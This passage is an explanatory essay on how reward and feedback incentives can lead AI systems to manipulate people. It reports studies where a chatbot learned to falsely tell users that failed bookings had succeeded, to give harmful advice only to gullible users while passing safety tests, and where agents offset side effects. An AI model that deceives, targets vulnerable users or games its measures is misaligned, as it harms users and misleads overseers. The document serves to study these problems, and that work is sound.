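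Training a chatbot on user feedback can create the same incentive, because the chatbot tries different replies and learns which ones earn more approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, with other language models playing the users and rating its replies. They trained the model over several rounds on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings. The experiments used 128,000 opening prompts about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

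When all users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage violence and drug use. It also learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings if the model didn't mention it.

The researchers then made only some users in the personal-problems setting susceptible. The prompts described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else appropriately. It learned to do this even when it wasn't told outright that these users were gullible.

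Training can favour such selective behaviour. For example, suppose susceptible users approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and good advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of harmful advice 10% of the time and good advice 70% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice only for the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

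Targeting raises average approval by only 1.2 points, but it is still the best policy. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see about two harmful ones. Subtracting a baseline from each rating wouldn't remove the incentive, because the model doesn't choose its users.

Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

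These experiments show what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The researchers acknowledge that some of the simulations were unrealistic. In the setting about risky decisions, for example, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

Later work makes the concern more plausible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences while instructing the models to remain truthful. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

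*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied automated classifiers to 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, while about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In separate data from users who rated replies, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. This doesn't show that Claude targeted anyone, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. But a developer who trained on these ratings without other safeguards could make such conversations more common.

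A chatbot that remembers its users has more information for telling them apart. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made flattery worse in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, but had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

A developer can't tell from approval alone whether a chatbot helped people or manipulated them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes what people believe and do. Its experiments involved people in the United States, Britain and India.

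### Tracing the routes to a reward

A developer can look for such incentives before training by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has arrows showing which variables affect which others, and it marks the agent's decision and reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can change its reward by influencing some variable X.

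Let U be the reward and d a possible decision. U(X_d) is the reward if X takes the value it would have under d, while the decision's other effects stay as they are under the best policy. The agent has a control incentive on X in a given situation if, for every best policy, some decision d makes

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows form a path from the decision through X to the reward. For the support agent, one path runs from its edits to the held-out customers' results to its reward. Fixing the baseline in advance removes the last arrow in this path.

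Their own example is a system that recommends posts to earn clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. It might favour posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system can then still raise its reward by choosing interesting posts, but not by changing the user's opinions.

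The separate model must predict what the user would have clicked before the recommendations changed her. If the developer trains it on ordinary browsing records, its predictions may include the effect of earlier posts on her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on each post when users see that post on its own.

A diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. It also leaves out side effects, such as when a system changes people's opinions without an incentive to do so. A developer who forgets to draw an arrow can miss an incentive.

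### Removing credit for some effects

Everitt's solution withholds credit for part of the system's causal effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

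Let Z be the delicate part and Z₀ the value it would have if the agent took some default action. A path-specific objective scores action a by

U(a, Z₀) − U(default action, Z₀).

The path-specific objective holds Z at its default value in both terms, so the agent gets no reward for changing it. Suppose a recommender raises a user's clicks from 100 to 130 a month. Better choices of articles account for 20 of the extra clicks, and narrowing her interests accounts for the other 10. A holdout would measure an effect of 30, but the path-specific objective would credit the agent with only 20.

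Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing them would not increase its reward, and it takes the long route.

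If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent will take the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world, but it has no reason to cause them.

The method requires the developer to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly a moral choice. Measurement is also hard, because a holdout measures the combined effect of all routes, and experiments generally can't separate the routes once the agent acts over several steps. The developer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions about how the delicate part would have changed.

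### When the system changes what people want

Rewarding satisfaction is especially hard when a system can change what satisfies people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more.

Let θₜ describe Bob's state of mind at step t. A recommender that maximizes his satisfaction at each moment tries to increase

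R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores −100 the first time, because he still dislikes them, and +100 each time afterwards. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him is the best policy if the recommender plans more than two steps ahead.

A holdout wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent had changed users' preferences. Those users would say they were satisfied with what they saw, and the developer would compare their ratings with those of people who still had their original preferences. The measured effect on satisfaction could be large and positive even if every user would have objected to the change in advance.

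Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it can cause other problems. If he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him believing in them even if he later changed his mind. The same rule can also lead a system to change someone. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

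Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, this rule allows only doing nothing. It would be too strict for a tutor or a therapist, whose job includes changing how people think.

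### What to compare the agent with

A causal effect needs a baseline, and so does any claim that a system has changed someone's preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how the choice of baseline affects an agent's incentives. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for side effects:

task reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state),

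where β sets the size of the penalty.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes it doesn't cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The world can't return to its starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt first.

An inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, removes this incentive but creates another. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. Suppose the rescue earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.05 points a step. With 40 steps left, the penalty for leaving the vase safe would total 2 points. The agent scores higher if it collects its reward and then puts the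 vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

A stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. An agent that moves a vase is penalized once and gains nothing by putting it back. This comparison can miss delayed harm, as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks several steps later. To catch such harm, researchers simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action.

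The same baselines have different weaknesses when a developer uses them to give credit:

| Baseline | Problem in a side-effect penalty | Problem in a reward for causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Preventing changes that others cause | Credit for improvements that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | Offsetting | Needs people who have never used the agent |
| Stepwise inaction | Can miss delayed harm | Credit for dependence the agent created |

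Withdrawing the tutor from current users resembles a stepwise baseline, since it compares their results with the tutor to their results if help stops now. The gain was 26 points against this baseline and 19.2 against an inaction baseline of students who had never had the tutor. Switching to a stepwise baseline can fix offsetting in a penalty, but it may not be safe in a reward.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, at each step and in total, from what they would have been under a baseline policy. It acknowledges that the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. A teenager's tastes, for instance, will change a great deal whatever a recommender does, so a recommender that kept them fixed would be influencing them strongly.

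### Gains that disappear later

An agent can also exploit the period over which a developer measures the agent's effect. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and earns $10 on each sale. Without a discount, 200 of them will buy this month and 300 next month. If the shop offers everyone $3 off this month, 350 will buy this month and 160 next month.

An experiment that stops after a month will show 150 extra sales and a profit of $450 after the cost of the discounts. Over two months, the shop gains only 10 sales and loses $950, because most of the extra customers would have bought in the second month anyway. The experiment correctly measured the effect on the first month's sales, so an agent rewarded each month for that effect will keep offering discounts.

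*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that companies often use short experiments to judge lasting changes to a product, which can lead to bad decisions. Waiting longer may not help. Huang and Ascarza (2024), in *Doing More with Less*, show that choosing customers by their estimated long-term response can also fail, because differences between customers that the model can't explain accumulate over time and can make the effect hard to detect.

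Suppose an offer raises a customer's spending by $1 a month for three months and then stops working. Monthly spending varies independently with a standard deviation of $20. The total effect is $3 whether the firm measures it over three months or 24, but the standard deviation of total spending grows from about $35 to $98, so the longer experiment needs eight times as many customers for the same precision. Dean Eckles describes a similar problem in medicine in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, where he says that many deaths in a five-year trial may have nothing to do with the treatment.

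Huang and Ascarza recommend using short-term behaviour to predict each customer's long-term value, then targeting customers by the offer's effect on that prediction. They make separate predictions of how long a customer will keep buying and how much she will buy. In simulations and a real application, targeting based on short-term signals led to significantly better long-term results than targeting based on the long-term outcome itself.

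This works only if early behaviour predicts later behaviour after an offer in the same way as it did in the records behind the prediction. If customers who bought in the first month used to be the most loyal, the shop's 150 early purchases will be wrongly counted as a gain in loyalty. The firm should therefore keep some long-running holdouts to check the predictions, even if the holdout results are too noisy for choosing individual customers.

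Measuring outcomes over a longer period also gives a system more opportunities to gain from changing people. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait loses the user's trust. But looking further ahead also makes converting Bob worthwhile. After its problems with flattery, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could penalize advice users come to regret, but not influence they come to endorse.

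### Prediction as a safer objective

A developer could avoid some of these incentives by training a system only to predict what people will do. If it is scored on how well it predicts old records, it can't improve its score by changing anyone, because the records are already fixed. Everitt and colleagues' recommender uses this property when it is rewarded for predicted clicks.

This is a good argument for accepting some of the inefficiency of outcome models. A recommender that shows people political articles they would have read anyway adds little value, but it has no incentive to make them more extreme. Dropping the reward for causal effect has much less benefit for a refund form, where everyone agrees on what counts as success.

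People act on predictions, so a predictive system can change the world even if its objective gives it no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and they didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

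Retention calls can create a similar loop, since a customer whom the call drives away makes the risk model's prediction look correct.

The incentive to influence people returns if the developer scores predictions on people the system has already influenced. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, the developer regularly copied the recommenders that earned the most clicks and discarded the worst. Without a path-specific objective, this selection favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. To keep a predictive objective safe, a developer has to score the system on people it hasn't influenced, such as a random group who never see its recommendations.

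A system with no incentive to change people may still change them. The developer can measure how much by comparing users' interests with those of the untreated group, but must keep the result out of the reward. Repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on this comparison would also turn it into an objective to exploit.
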